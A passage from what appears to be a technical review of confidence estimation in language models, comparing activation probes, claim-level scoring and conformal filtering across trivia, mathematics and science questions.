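Training on about 160 trivia questions gave robust results on the recall sets, but AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance even with all 48,540. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the activations did contain useful information about these problems that the trivia direction did not capture.

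A newer test gave a very different result. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a logistic probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe used the model's activations after it had finished reasoning and just before it answered. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on new TriviaQA questions and, on two other recall datasets, 0.91 (EntityQuestions) and 0.83 (Natural Questions). It was 0.86 on MATH-500, although the probe was not trained on any mathematics. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 on the same MATH-500 answers.

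The probe's calibration did not transfer from TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.015, to MATH-500, where it was 0.398. The model got 94% of the mathematics answers right, so if the probe was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 55%. Its Brier score on MATH-500 was 0.236, worse than the 0.053 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 0.94. Someone with a set of marked mathematics answers could rescale the probe's confidence without changing how it ranks the answers.

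The high AUROC on MATH-500 also calls for some caution. Xi and colleagues could score only 70% of the responses, and 94% of those were correct, which leaves about 200 wrong ones. The model made ten attempts at each problem, so these errors probably come from far fewer than 200 problems.

The two studies differ in models, question sets and accuracy, but the position of the probe probably explains part of their disagreement. The probe that failed on GSM8K read the activations before the model had done any work on the problem, and the one that succeeded on MATH-500 read them after the work was done. The results of Orgad and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since probing at the answer helped much more on mathematics than on trivia.

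Two other studies support this explanation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes on activations from before the answer became less useful when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at high effort. They had an AUROC of 0.64 for predicting whether the majority of five answers would be right. A small nonlinear network reached 0.76, so the linear probes had missed some of the information. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that, before the model wrote anything, a linear probe identified the correct multiple-choice option more reliably on two knowledge tasks than on two reasoning tasks. It cautions that the information may still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

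Xi and colleagues also used the probe to train a model to state its confidence. They replaced the confidence scores in Qwen3-14B's trivia answers with the probe's scores and trained the base model to imitate the edited answers. On MATH-500, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.72 after the same training with the original scores. Users of such a model would not need access to its activations.

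### Adding steps, or adding science

A better way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to keep the facts the same and add steps. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this with true and false statements about cities. The simplest had the form "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones listed five cities and stated how many were in Germany. A second series used sums with one, two or three operations.

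Probes separated true from false almost perfectly for the simple statements. But a probe trained on lists of two cities, which a model can check without real counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

Yet probes trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements. In these tests, adding steps lowered AUROC more than switching from arithmetic to geography did.

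The experiment used models with at most 9 billion parameters, which judged finished statements without writing any working. A model that solves the capacitor problem in writing can refer back to its intermediate results, which may make a mistake easier to detect. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

Probes can also fail to transfer when the topic changes, even if the questions still mostly test recall. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets. Those trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. But probes did not transfer between BioASQ, the biomedical set, and the other datasets, and the two mathematics sets were similarly isolated. A chemist therefore can't assume that a probe trained on trivia will work even on questions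 that only require recalling chemical facts.

Xi and colleagues had better results with scientific and other specialist knowledge. They trained a probe on MMLU and tested it on MMLU-Pro, where AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 and ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. However, they had removed calculation-heavy subjects from MMLU and used only the knowledge categories of MMLU-Pro.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on MMLU and tested them on the graduate science questions in GPQA's diamond subset. The probes choose among the four answer options instead of predicting whether an answer is right. Without further training, they were 68% accurate for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, compared with 25% for guessing. Training them further on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference. Some information about the answer therefore seems to take a similar form in both benchmarks, but the result does not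 show that a probe could identify R1's wrong answers. None of these experiments trained a correctness probe on recall questions and tested it on GPQA or SciBench.

### Features for known and unknown things

One possible reason for poor transfer is that trivia-trained probes mostly detect whether a model recognises the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of recognition in small Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. They found some features that were active for people and things the model knew about, and others that were active for those it did not. Changing these features affected whether the model declined to answer.

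Several results from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fit this explanation. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" were at the bottom of the trivia-trained ranking. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but a birth year for A. A. Milne that was ten years too late also scored very high. The model evidently had some information about Milne, but not enough to get the date right.

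Such a feature would be even less useful for the capacitor problem, because spheres, charge and permittivity are familiar to the model whether it applies Gauss's law correctly or splits the charge evenly.

Even on recall questions, the probe built by Xi and colleagues mainly separated questions the model knew from questions it didn't. When they compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. On MMLU questions where the model chose the same wrong option in every order of the options, its accuracy was 4% and the probe's average confidence was 67%.

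Knowing the relevant facts does not guarantee a right answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates and separately tested whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. For 61% of the wrong choices in one Claude setting, the model answered both separate tests correctly. A signal that tracks only whether the model knows these facts would miss such errors. The study examined answers, not activations, so it does not show how a probe would perform on these errors.

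Recognition of people and things can't be the whole explanation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction worked on simple sums, which have no obscure subject to recognise, and Xi and colleagues' probe ranked mathematics answers well. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would remove the known-entity features from the activations and check whether a trivia-trained probe still worked on each kind of question.

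### Evidence for a general signal

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

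The logical statements were short, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", so this is not evidence about long derivations. The probes also failed almost completely to detect when the model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction can exist even when training on one kind of question fails to find it.

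Ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary. When Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by how much the activations vary, similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. They therefore question a common argument against a general signal, which is that directions from different datasets are mostly close to perpendicular. Azizian and colleagues found this using cosine similarity, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported the same for school science, biology and common misconceptions in two small models.

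This weakens the geometric argument but does not explain the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured directly. Their probes did substantially worse on a dataset when trained only on the other six. A single probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as the separate probes. Both studies found that one probe can work on many kinds of question if it is trained on all of them. Their conclusions differ on whether this amounts to a general signal, but either way a chemist would want chemistry problems in the training set.

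Poor training data may keep a probe from finding a signal that does transfer. If a model's right answers to trivia tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, for example, a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, prevented this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not do this from length alone.

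In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, these trivia-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.69–0.76 on TriviaQA, 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA. They beat conventional probes in five of the six tests on new datasets, although the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens. All three datasets test recall, so it is unknown whether this method would help on multi-step questions.

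## Scoring long answers claim by claim

Probes, like most of the methods discussed so far, give each answer a single score. This is enough for a birthday or a capacitance, but a biography may contain thirty statements, some true and some false, and one score does not help a reader find the false ones. Claim-level methods split a long answer into separately checkable claims and give each one a confidence score.

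### A short biography

Suppose a model writes: "Jane Austen was born in Steventon in 1775. She published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1813 and died in Bath in 1817." An evaluator splits the text into claims, usually with a language model, and checks each one against an encyclopedia. To get confidence scores, the evaluator has the model write ten more biographies of Austen and calculates the share that support each claim.

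| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Austen was born in Steventon | 0.8 | Yes |
| She was born in 1775 | 1.0 | Yes |
| She published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1813 | 1.0 | Yes |
| She died in Bath | 0.6 | No (Winchester) |
| She died in 1817 | 1.0 | Yes |

The evaluator then treats every claim as a separate answer. The three claims at 1.0 are all true, so they have no gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap is 0.2 for the Steventon claim and 0.6 for the Bath claim, which gives an ECE of (0.2 + 0.6)/5 = 0.16. AUROC is 1, because the false claim has the lowest score. Five claims are far too few for reliable estimates, so evaluators pool the claims from hundreds of biographies.

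The splitting and checking come from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. Liu and Wu explain in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) that FActScore splits a text into claims and labels each one true or false, and that its first test revealed many errors in model-written biographies. The score is the share of claims that are true, which is 0.8 for the Austen biography. It measures accuracy, not confidence, and does not account for omissions.

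Later researchers added confidence scores. Band and colleagues scored biographies claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into a question and checked whether repeated answers agreed.

### How well calibrated the claims are

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared several confidence scores on seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people and answered questions from two broader sets, LongFact and WildHallu. LongFact covers 38 topics, and WildHallu's subjects come from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

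| Confidence score | Biographies, ECE | Biographies, AUROC | LongFact, ECE | LongFact, AUROC | WildHallu, ECE | WildHallu, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of further samples that support the claim | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.773 | 0.111 | 0.820 |
| The same, leaving out samples that don't mention it | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.585 | 0.219 | 0.654 |
| P(True), with context | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.744 | 0.125 | 0.835 |
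| Stated confidence from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 0.669 | 0.053 | 0.798 |

The methods in the first two rows differ only in how they treat biographies that don't mention a claim. If three of ten further biographies support the claim and seven don't mention it, the confidence is 0.3 by the first method and 1 by the second. The first method did much better, so a fact's absence from most of a model's biographies of a person is a useful sign that the fact may be wrong.

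Scores for whole answers can hide errors in the scores for individual claims. Suppose an answer contains a false claim scored at 0.9 and a true one scored at 0.1. Its average confidence is 0.5 and half its claims are true, so it looks perfectly calibrated, although both scores are badly wrong. With the method in the first row, Llama's ECE on biographies was 0.056 for whole answers and 0.100 for individual claims.

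### Training a model to score its own claims

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) introduced CURE, a method that trains Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence for each. A program can then drop the claims below a chosen confidence before the model writes its final answer.

After some preparatory training, CURE teaches confidence and accuracy in separate stages. In the confidence stage, another model corrects the scores in Llama's output without changing the claims, and Llama learns to prefer the corrected version. In the accuracy stage, reinforcement learning gives 0.4 for each true claim and −0.6 for each false one, but leaves the text that expresses confidence out of the update. A claim with probability $p$ of being true earns on average

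$$0.4p - 0.6(1-p) = p - 0.6$$

so the model gains by including a claim only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and calibration together instead, about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

On biographies, CURE raised the share of true claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its confidence scores were worse than those the researchers calculated from the original model's token probabilities. ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.268, while AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang point out that the original model was often wrong and gave uniformly low confidence, which helps its calibration. That could explain the original model's lower ECE but not its higher AUROC. CURE would have had a better Brier score, 0.225, if it had given every claim a confidence of 0.659.

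Results were better on two broader sets of factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact. The evidence that CURE makes a model write fewer false claims is stronger than the evidence that it makes the remaining confidence scores trustworthy. All of its tests were on factual claims, so they do not show how it would handle a derivation.

### A short physics solution

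Suppose a model's only mistake on the capacitor problem is using the area of a whole sphere for each half. Its solution splits into seven claims.

| | Claim | True? | Follows from what came before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inner sphere has radius $a$ and charge $Q$ | Yes | Given in the question |
| 2 | The field in both materials is $E = A/r^2$ | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Gauss's law gives $4\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)A = Q$ | No | No |
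| 4 | The voltage is $V = A(b-a)/(ab)$ | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | So $V = Q(b-a)/[4\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)ab]$ | No | Yes |
| 6 | Capacitance is charge divided by voltage | Yes | Definition |
| 7 | So $C = 4\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)ab/(b-a)$ | No | Yes |

Claims 5 and 7 follow validly from claim 3, which is false. A checker who asks whether each formula is correct will mark all three claims wrong, while one who asks whether each step follows will mark only claim 3 wrong. The two sets of labels give different calibration results for the same confidence scores. The Austen biography did not require this choice, because an error about her place of death does not make the claim about her year of birth wrong.

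Four of the seven claims are true, so the response scores 57% even though its final answer is wrong. Restating five more details from the question would have raised the score to 75% without correcting the answer. A biography can also contain trivial claims, but it has no single conclusion that the reader mainly needs.

An encyclopedia is not enough to check the important claims either. It probably gives the capacitance of a spherical capacitor with one material, $4\pi\varepsilon\,ab/(b-a)$, but not of one with a different material in each half. An automatic checker might even accept claim 7 because it closely resembles the standard formula. Someone has to work through the problem to be sure.

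Agreement among samples is also harder to interpret than it is for biographies, where leaving out a fact may be a sign of doubt. A solution may leave out a step only because the model used another method. For example, another correct solution treats the two halves as separate capacitors in parallel and adds their capacitances, without mentioning $A$. If most further samples use this method, claims 2 and 4 get low confidence although both are true.

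Finally, scoring claims separately can produce scores that contradict each other. If claim 7 depends on claim 3, it cannot be more likely to be true than claim 3 unless a later mistake cancels an error in claim 3. Separate scoring could still assign confidences of 0.6 to claim 3 and 0.9 to claim 7.

Müller and colleagues left claim-level methods out of their science benchmark because checking so many trivial claims would have taken far more computation than answer agreement, already the most computationally demanding method they used. They report no calibration results from their trials of claim-level methods, so the omission is not evidence that the scores would have been poorly calibrated.

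In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested claim-level methods on scientific topics. They wrote 400 questions about chemistry, physics, biology and geography that call for long answers. One simple method scores each claim by the average probability that further sampled answers imply it. Across these and other questions, it did as well as or better than more complicated methods. Scoring claims also generally worked better than scoring sentences.

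This supports using the method outside biographies. But none of the compared methods considers how claims depend on each other. Even the graph-based ones link each claim to the sampled answers that contain it, not to its premises. The results are therefore better evidence for using the method on scientific descriptions than on derivations.

### Choosing which claims to keep

A reader with a list of scored claims still has to decide which ones to believe. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off so that, with a set probability, every claim above it is true. The cut-off comes from examples that people have already marked:

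1. Collect $n$ answers and mark every claim in them true or false.
2. For each answer, record the highest confidence of any false claim.
3. Sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate you are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims whose confidence is above this value.

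Suppose the highest confidence of a false claim is 0.1 in the first of nine marked biographies, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 0.9. For an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth value, 0.8. This cut-off removes the false claim about Bath from the Austen biography, but also the true one about Steventon.

If a new biography comes from the same source as the nine, the highest confidence among its false claims is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten values are sorted from lowest to highest. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth of the original nine, in which case the cut-off removes every false claim. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that the order of the marked examples and the new one carries no information.

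The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or random, but with random scores the cut-off would remove most of the true claims along with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this method to GPT-4's answers to 50 requests from each of three sets: biographies, Natural Questions and MATH (mathematics problems). They marked the claims by hand and scored each one by how many of five further answers contained it. They then repeatedly set the cut-off on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. The average error rate closely matched the target, but because the samples were so small, the rate for any one cut-off typically differed from the average by about nine percentage points.

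To reduce the share of biographies with at least one false claim to 20%, the method had to remove about half of all claims. On MATH, removing about 10% of claims cut the error rate by about 15 points. This may not mean that the method works better on mathematics, because GPT-4 made far fewer errors on MATH to begin with, and the test checked whether each remaining claim was true, not whether the remaining steps still made sense together.

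### Keeping claims with their premises

Removing individual claims from a solution can make it impossible to follow. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the older method deletes an expression for the slope of a line but keeps the next step, which begins by setting "these" equal. They propose a stricter standard called coherent factuality, which requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge.

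To meet this standard, a language model draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The method then keeps a claim only if it also keeps every claim it depends on. In the capacitor solution, removing claim 3 would also remove claims 5 and 7, while claims 2 and 4 could stay. The cut-off still comes from marked examples, but the filter now selects whole groups of connected claims.

The method can also use the graph to improve the scores. One version averages each claim's risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it, so doubt about later steps lowers confidence in earlier ones.

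The table compares the two methods. An answer counts as an error if any remaining claim fails the requirement.

| Test set | Requirement | Error rate before filtering | Error rate after | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Every claim is true | 70–75% | 20% | About half |
| Natural Questions | Every claim is true | 22% | 7% | About three-quarters |
| MATH | Every claim is true | 25% | About 10% | About 90% |
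| MATH | Every claim follows from the others kept | 28% | 10% | Nearly 80% |
| MATH | Every claim follows from the others kept | 28% | 15% | Nearly 90% |

The older method missed its targets when Rubin-Toles and colleagues judged it by the stricter standard. They also gave the filtered solutions back to GPT-4 to complete. At a target error rate of 10%, 11% of the completed solutions were wrong when the filter had kept claims together with their premises, compared with 17% when it had evaluated each claim separately.

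At the same 10% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer. A chemist could, for example, get a reliable first half of an equilibrium calculation but no concentration.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw the same kind of graph for biographies but got nonsensical graphs with loops, because facts about a person's life mostly don't depend on one another. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of answer differ in structure. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions with many claims, which are common in science. The main test also reused the small MATH sample from the earlier study.

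A simpler approach is to keep a solution only up to the first doubtful step. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a cut-off that limits how often the kept part contains an error. In one of its examples, from GSM8K, James has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, and the task is to find what percentage of his cards are then of one type. The model left out the lost cards and wrote a new total of 104 instead of 96. An automatic checker gave this step a risk of 0.473. It gave the next four steps risks of 0.043 or less because each one followed correctly from the wrong total, even though they led to a wrong answer.

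At the GSM8K cut-off of 0.156, a filter that judged each step separately would delete the wrong total but keep the wrong answer. Cutting the solution off at the first doubtful step removes both. At a target error rate of 5%, this cut-off method kept 82% of steps on GSM8K, compared with 78% for a method that accepts or rejects whole solutions, although the margins of error overlap.

These tests all use mathematics, but Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, apply a method closely related to coherent factuality to PhyX, a set of physics problems with images. They report that 91.7% of the reasoning was scientifically valid but only 50.1% of the answers were correct, which again shows that guaranteeing the steps does not guarantee the answer. The evidence is weak because the accuracy is only 0.3 points above DeepSeek-R1's and the paper gives GPT-4 two different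 scores on the same test, 43.5% and 45.8%.

### Moving a cut-off from biographies to science

A cut-off set on marked biographies comes with no guarantee for equilibrium calculations, because the new questions do not resemble the marked ones. If the cut-off is 0.8 and a model makes the same mistake in every attempt at a problem, the false claim gets a confidence of 1 and passes. If false claims rarely get such high confidence in biographies, the marked examples cannot be used to estimate how often they do in chemistry.

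The right cut-off can differ greatly even within mathematics. Cheung and colleagues' method set it at 0.995 for arithmetic expressions but at 0.156 for GSM8K. At 0.995, the method would have accepted the wrong total of 104 in the GSM8K problem about the cards.

Changing the model can also break the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set cut-offs on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims written by Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high. A user would need to label new examples after switching models, even if the questions stayed the same.

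*C-GRPO* (2026) proves a limit on how much such a change can weaken the guarantee, based on the total variation distance between the old and new examples. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources, and it runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no overlap. If the original guarantee is that 90% of filtered answers are free of errors and the distance is 0.3, at least 60% will still be free of errors. But requests for biographies and equilibrium problems are always distinguishable, so the distance between them is 1 and the guaranteed share falls to zero.

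This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller. When *C-GRPO* set a cut-off on GSM8K and tested it on the hard subset of GPQA, the result stayed well above the theoretical limit. If the limit is low, though, a result well above it can still miss the target, which was 88% in this test.

### Guarantees for separate groups

Mixing science questions into the marked examples does not fully solve the problem, because the guarantee covers only the average over all questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are for biographies and 100 are equilibrium problems. If 95% of the filtered biographies and 45% of the filtered chemistry solutions are free of errors, the overall figure is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. But a chemist who uses the method only for equilibrium problems would get errors in 55% of the solutions.

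Liu and Wu measured this effect in biographies that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote about 8,541 people. They sorted the people into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex. After an ordinary correction to Llama's agreement scores, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points overall but 24 points in the worst group. Ordinary conformal prediction had almost no error overall, but in some settings it missed its target by an average of about 10 points within groups.

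Group-wise methods make a separate adjustment for each group. One repeatedly finds the group with the largest error and corrects the scores there. Another fits a single formula with a term for each group. The second method reduced the gap in the worst group from 24 points to about 8 and slightly improved the overall figure. Group-wise conformal prediction also came closer to its targets within groups, but the improvement was smaller.

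These methods could help a chemist who has marked solutions to equilibrium problems and can tell in advance which questions belong to that group. If the groups don't overlap, the chemist can simply set a separate cut-off for each. For an error rate of 5%, the formula requires at least 19 marked solutions from the group, and with fewer, the only safe choice is to return nothing.

Group-wise methods cannot correct for a group that is missing from the marked examples, so dividing biographies by sex or profession will not produce a cut-off for chemistry. They also don't separate true claims from false ones within a group any better than the original scores do. If a model is equally confident in its right and wrong equilibrium calculations, a cut-off that meets the target may have to remove nearly all of those calculations.

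## What evidence would show that a finding transfers

Suppose researchers compare several confidence methods on trivia and find that answer agreement does best. A chemist who wants to use agreement on equilibrium calculations could hope for any of four things to carry over. The table lists them from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Test on science questions |
|---|---|
| The same method is still the best | Order all the methods by AUROC on recall and on science, and compare the two orders |
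| Its scores still separate right answers from wrong ones | AUROC is clearly above 0.5 and close to its value on recall |
| Its scores are calibrated after refitting | Fit a correction to some marked science answers. On other science answers, ECE is low and the Brier score is better than a constant score would get |
| Its scores are calibrated with no refitting | Apply the method exactly as fitted on recall, and require the same ECE and Brier results |

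Knowing which method is best helps a chemist choose one, but even the best may be useless if all the methods are poor. A method that is calibrated only after refitting doesn't help a chemist who has no marked answers to refit it on.

The Brier condition excludes an empty success, because refitting can turn any useless method into a perfectly calibrated one that gives every answer the same score. If the accuracy is $a$, the constant score has a Brier score of

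$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a)$$

which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy. A refitted method has to score lower than that to be of any use for telling answers apart.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) give an example that passes. They predicted whether a model's answers to clinical questions were right from three features of its written reasoning: its length, the number of questions in it, and how often the word "Wait" occurred. They fitted the predictor on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, ECE on the common medical specialties was 0.014 and the Brier score was 0.095. The model was right about 85% of the time, so giving every answer a score of 85% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.13. This is evidence that the method is calibrated after fitting on the same kind of question, but not that it is calibrated without such fitting.

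### The effect of difficulty

A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 at 85% accuracy and 0.40 at 50% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.5 in both cases. A higher ECE on physics than on trivia may therefore show only that the physics questions were harder.

Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval to measure the effect of difficulty by itself. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks for the age at which the person will die, with the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The topic and format stay the same while the difficulty changes. US life tables give the true probability for every guess:

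$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here $k$ is the guess, $r$ is the allowed error in years, $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age.

On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the 11 models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The models went from overconfident to underconfident although the subject stayed the same, because the true probability rose by 82 points and their confidence rose by only 46.

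The effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it does not adjust at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six, and it was almost exactly 1 for Claude Haiku 3. Some models had probably memorised the life tables, since about 22% of responses used specific values from them, but the shift from overconfidence to underconfidence also appeared in the responses that showed no sign of memorisation.

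The same study allows a comparison at nearly equal accuracy between SciQ, which mostly tests recall of school science, and logic problems from the US law school admission test, which need several steps. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | SciQ accuracy (%) | SciQ ECE | Logic accuracy (%) | Logic ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6 | 0.04 | 95.3 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | 0.03 | 96.5 | 0.01 |
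| GPT-o3 | 98.1 | 0.15 | 96.5 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.9 | 0.05 | 45.3 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1 | 0.11 | 34.9 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 96.9 | 0.05 | 36.0 | 0.50 |

The three models that solved nearly all the logic problems had about the same ECE on both sets. The three that failed most of them had a far higher ECE on logic. This suggests that the difference in ECE depended more on accuracy than on the need for reasoning. But only 86 logic problems remained after the researchers removed any that at least one model had not answered in a usable form, and the best models got only three or four wrong. A model can also have about the same ECE on both sets while erring in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1 was underconfident by about four points on SciQ and overconfident by about four on logic.

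Difficulty has just as large an effect within factual recall. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured stated confidence on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.071 on TriviaQA, where it answered 90% of questions correctly, 0.315 on FaVIQ, where it answered 56% correctly, and 0.450 on SimpleQA, where it answered 35% correctly. If SimpleQA had been a physics set, a reader might have attributed its higher ECE to the subject instead of the difficulty.

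One remedy is to compare sets on which the model is equally accurate, but selecting answers by whether they are right distorts calibration. If a model gives 100 recall answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 are right, its scores are perfectly calibrated. Deleting 40 of the right answers lowers accuracy to 67% and makes the same scores look 13 points overconfident. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prove the extreme case, that any confidence above zero looks miscalibrated on a set of only wrong answers. It is safer to estimate each question's difficulty from other models' answers and to select recall and science questions in the same way, so that any remaining distortion affects both.

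### Corrections fitted on recall

Researchers often refit scores before measuring calibration, and temperature scaling is the usual way. For a score that weighs "right" against "wrong", dividing the raw outputs by a temperature $T$ changes the odds:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose that recall answers with a score of 0.90 are right 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 corrects this by taking the square root of the odds, which turns 9 to 1 (0.90) into 3 to 1 (0.75). If science answers with the same original score are right only half the time, the correction reduces their overconfidence from 40 points to 25. It helps, but the science scores are still not calibrated.

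A higher temperature cannot close this gap. Every root of 9 is greater than 1, so the corrected score always stays above 0.5. The correction also needs a shift:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

With $T = 2$ and $b = -\ln 3$, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. Finding $b$ requires marked science answers. If the scores are just too high or too low overall, a modest number may be enough. At 50% accuracy, 100 marked answers estimate the average accuracy with a standard error of five percentage points.

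Refitting can look more general than it is when it is tested only on the datasets used for fitting. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) compared four ways of turning raw scores into confidences between 0 and 1. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of the scores, was among the most accurate and did not harm the ranking of answers. The researchers fitted the corrections on training questions pooled from all their datasets and measured this accuracy on test questions from the same datasets. To learn whether a correction transfers, they would have had to leave one dataset out of the fitting and test on it.

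### Format, length and style of answer

Chhikara also gave the models the same SimpleQA questions with four answer options. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly 80% in both conditions, and ECE fell because accuracy rose until it almost matched that confidence. Comparing open-ended trivia with multiple-choice GPQA could therefore make calibration seem better on science when the improvement came from the format.

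Answer format can also change which uncertainty method works better. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, methods that compare sampled answers from GPT-4o-mini did better than the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA but worse on MMLU. MMLU also tests mostly recall, but its answers are single letters, so comparing samples gives little information.

Long answers harm some methods much more than others. The same benchmark used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well scores rank answers. This ratio is the gain in quality from discarding the least trusted answers, as a share of the gain from a perfect ranking. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the product of token probabilities, the ratio fell from 0.71 on answers of one or two characters to 0.26 on answers longer than about 210 characters. For DegMat, which measures how far sampled answers imply one another, the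 ratio was 0.64 on the shortest answers and 0.63 on the longest. The long answers came partly from translation and summarisation, so the task changed along with the length.

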